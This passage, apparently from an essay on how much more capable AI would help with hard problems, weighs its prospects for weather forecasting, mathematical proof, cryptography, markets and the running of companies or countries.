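The huge estimate applied to only one forecasting method, which was to search for a past day that closely resembled today and copy what happened next. Such close matches are extremely rare for the whole atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that neural networks instead learn a general rule for how one state of the weather turns into the next, and can apply what they learn in one region to another. Asking the seven questions would have led to a more hopeful answer than the estimate did, since partial success counts, approximations are useful and no adversary makes the weather hard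 to predict.

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder test because an almost correct proof doesn't establish the result. But nobody designed the problem to resist solvers, and the main evidence that it was out of reach was that people had failed to prove it since 1859. AI proved it in November 2026, which suggests that an opponent who can choose the problem instance is a more serious obstacle than the lack of approximate answers.

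In some cases, the difficulty moved to collecting data. AI weather models need far less computing per forecast than physics-based ones, but they depend on a complete record that people built by combining decades of observations with physics-based simulations. AlphaFold relied on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. Without those data, even a more capable program might not have succeeded until someone collected them.

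Computation can also make up for a shortage of records. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an AI weather model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial climate, then trained a second model on it to forecast weeks ahead in a single step. Once adapted to real conditions, the second model had skill comparable to that of the European centre's system for forecasts at that range. But a model can't learn from a simulation what the simulation leaves out, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that gaps in training data partly explain why AI models struggle with unprecedented extreme weather.

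### Where the questions give no verdict

Before July 2026, the answers to the seven questions would have been the same for the signature scheme HAWK as for AES, yet AI found a weakness in HAWK and nobody has found one in full AES. The questions can help identify tasks whose difficulty depends on whether a shortcut exists, but only research on the particular scheme gives evidence about whether one does.

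Markets are unclear for another reason. How much a more capable AI helps depends on who else has one. An AI that finds a pattern in share prices can profit from it, but its own trades move prices and weaken the pattern, and rivals will look for the same one. The first very capable trader could make a fortune, but most of the advantage disappears if everyone has an equally capable AI.

It is also hard to tell whether more capability would help much with running a company or a country. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps more with short-term goals than with long-term ones, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and that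 finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult.

Nobody knows how much predictable structure remains to be found in politics or business. People have found a great deal in other fields after experts thought little was left, but that doesn't show there is more to find in politics or business. A capable AI could test its ideas on small decisions and learn from the results. For decisions whose results take ten years to appear, it would have to wait or find earlier signs that predict the outcome.
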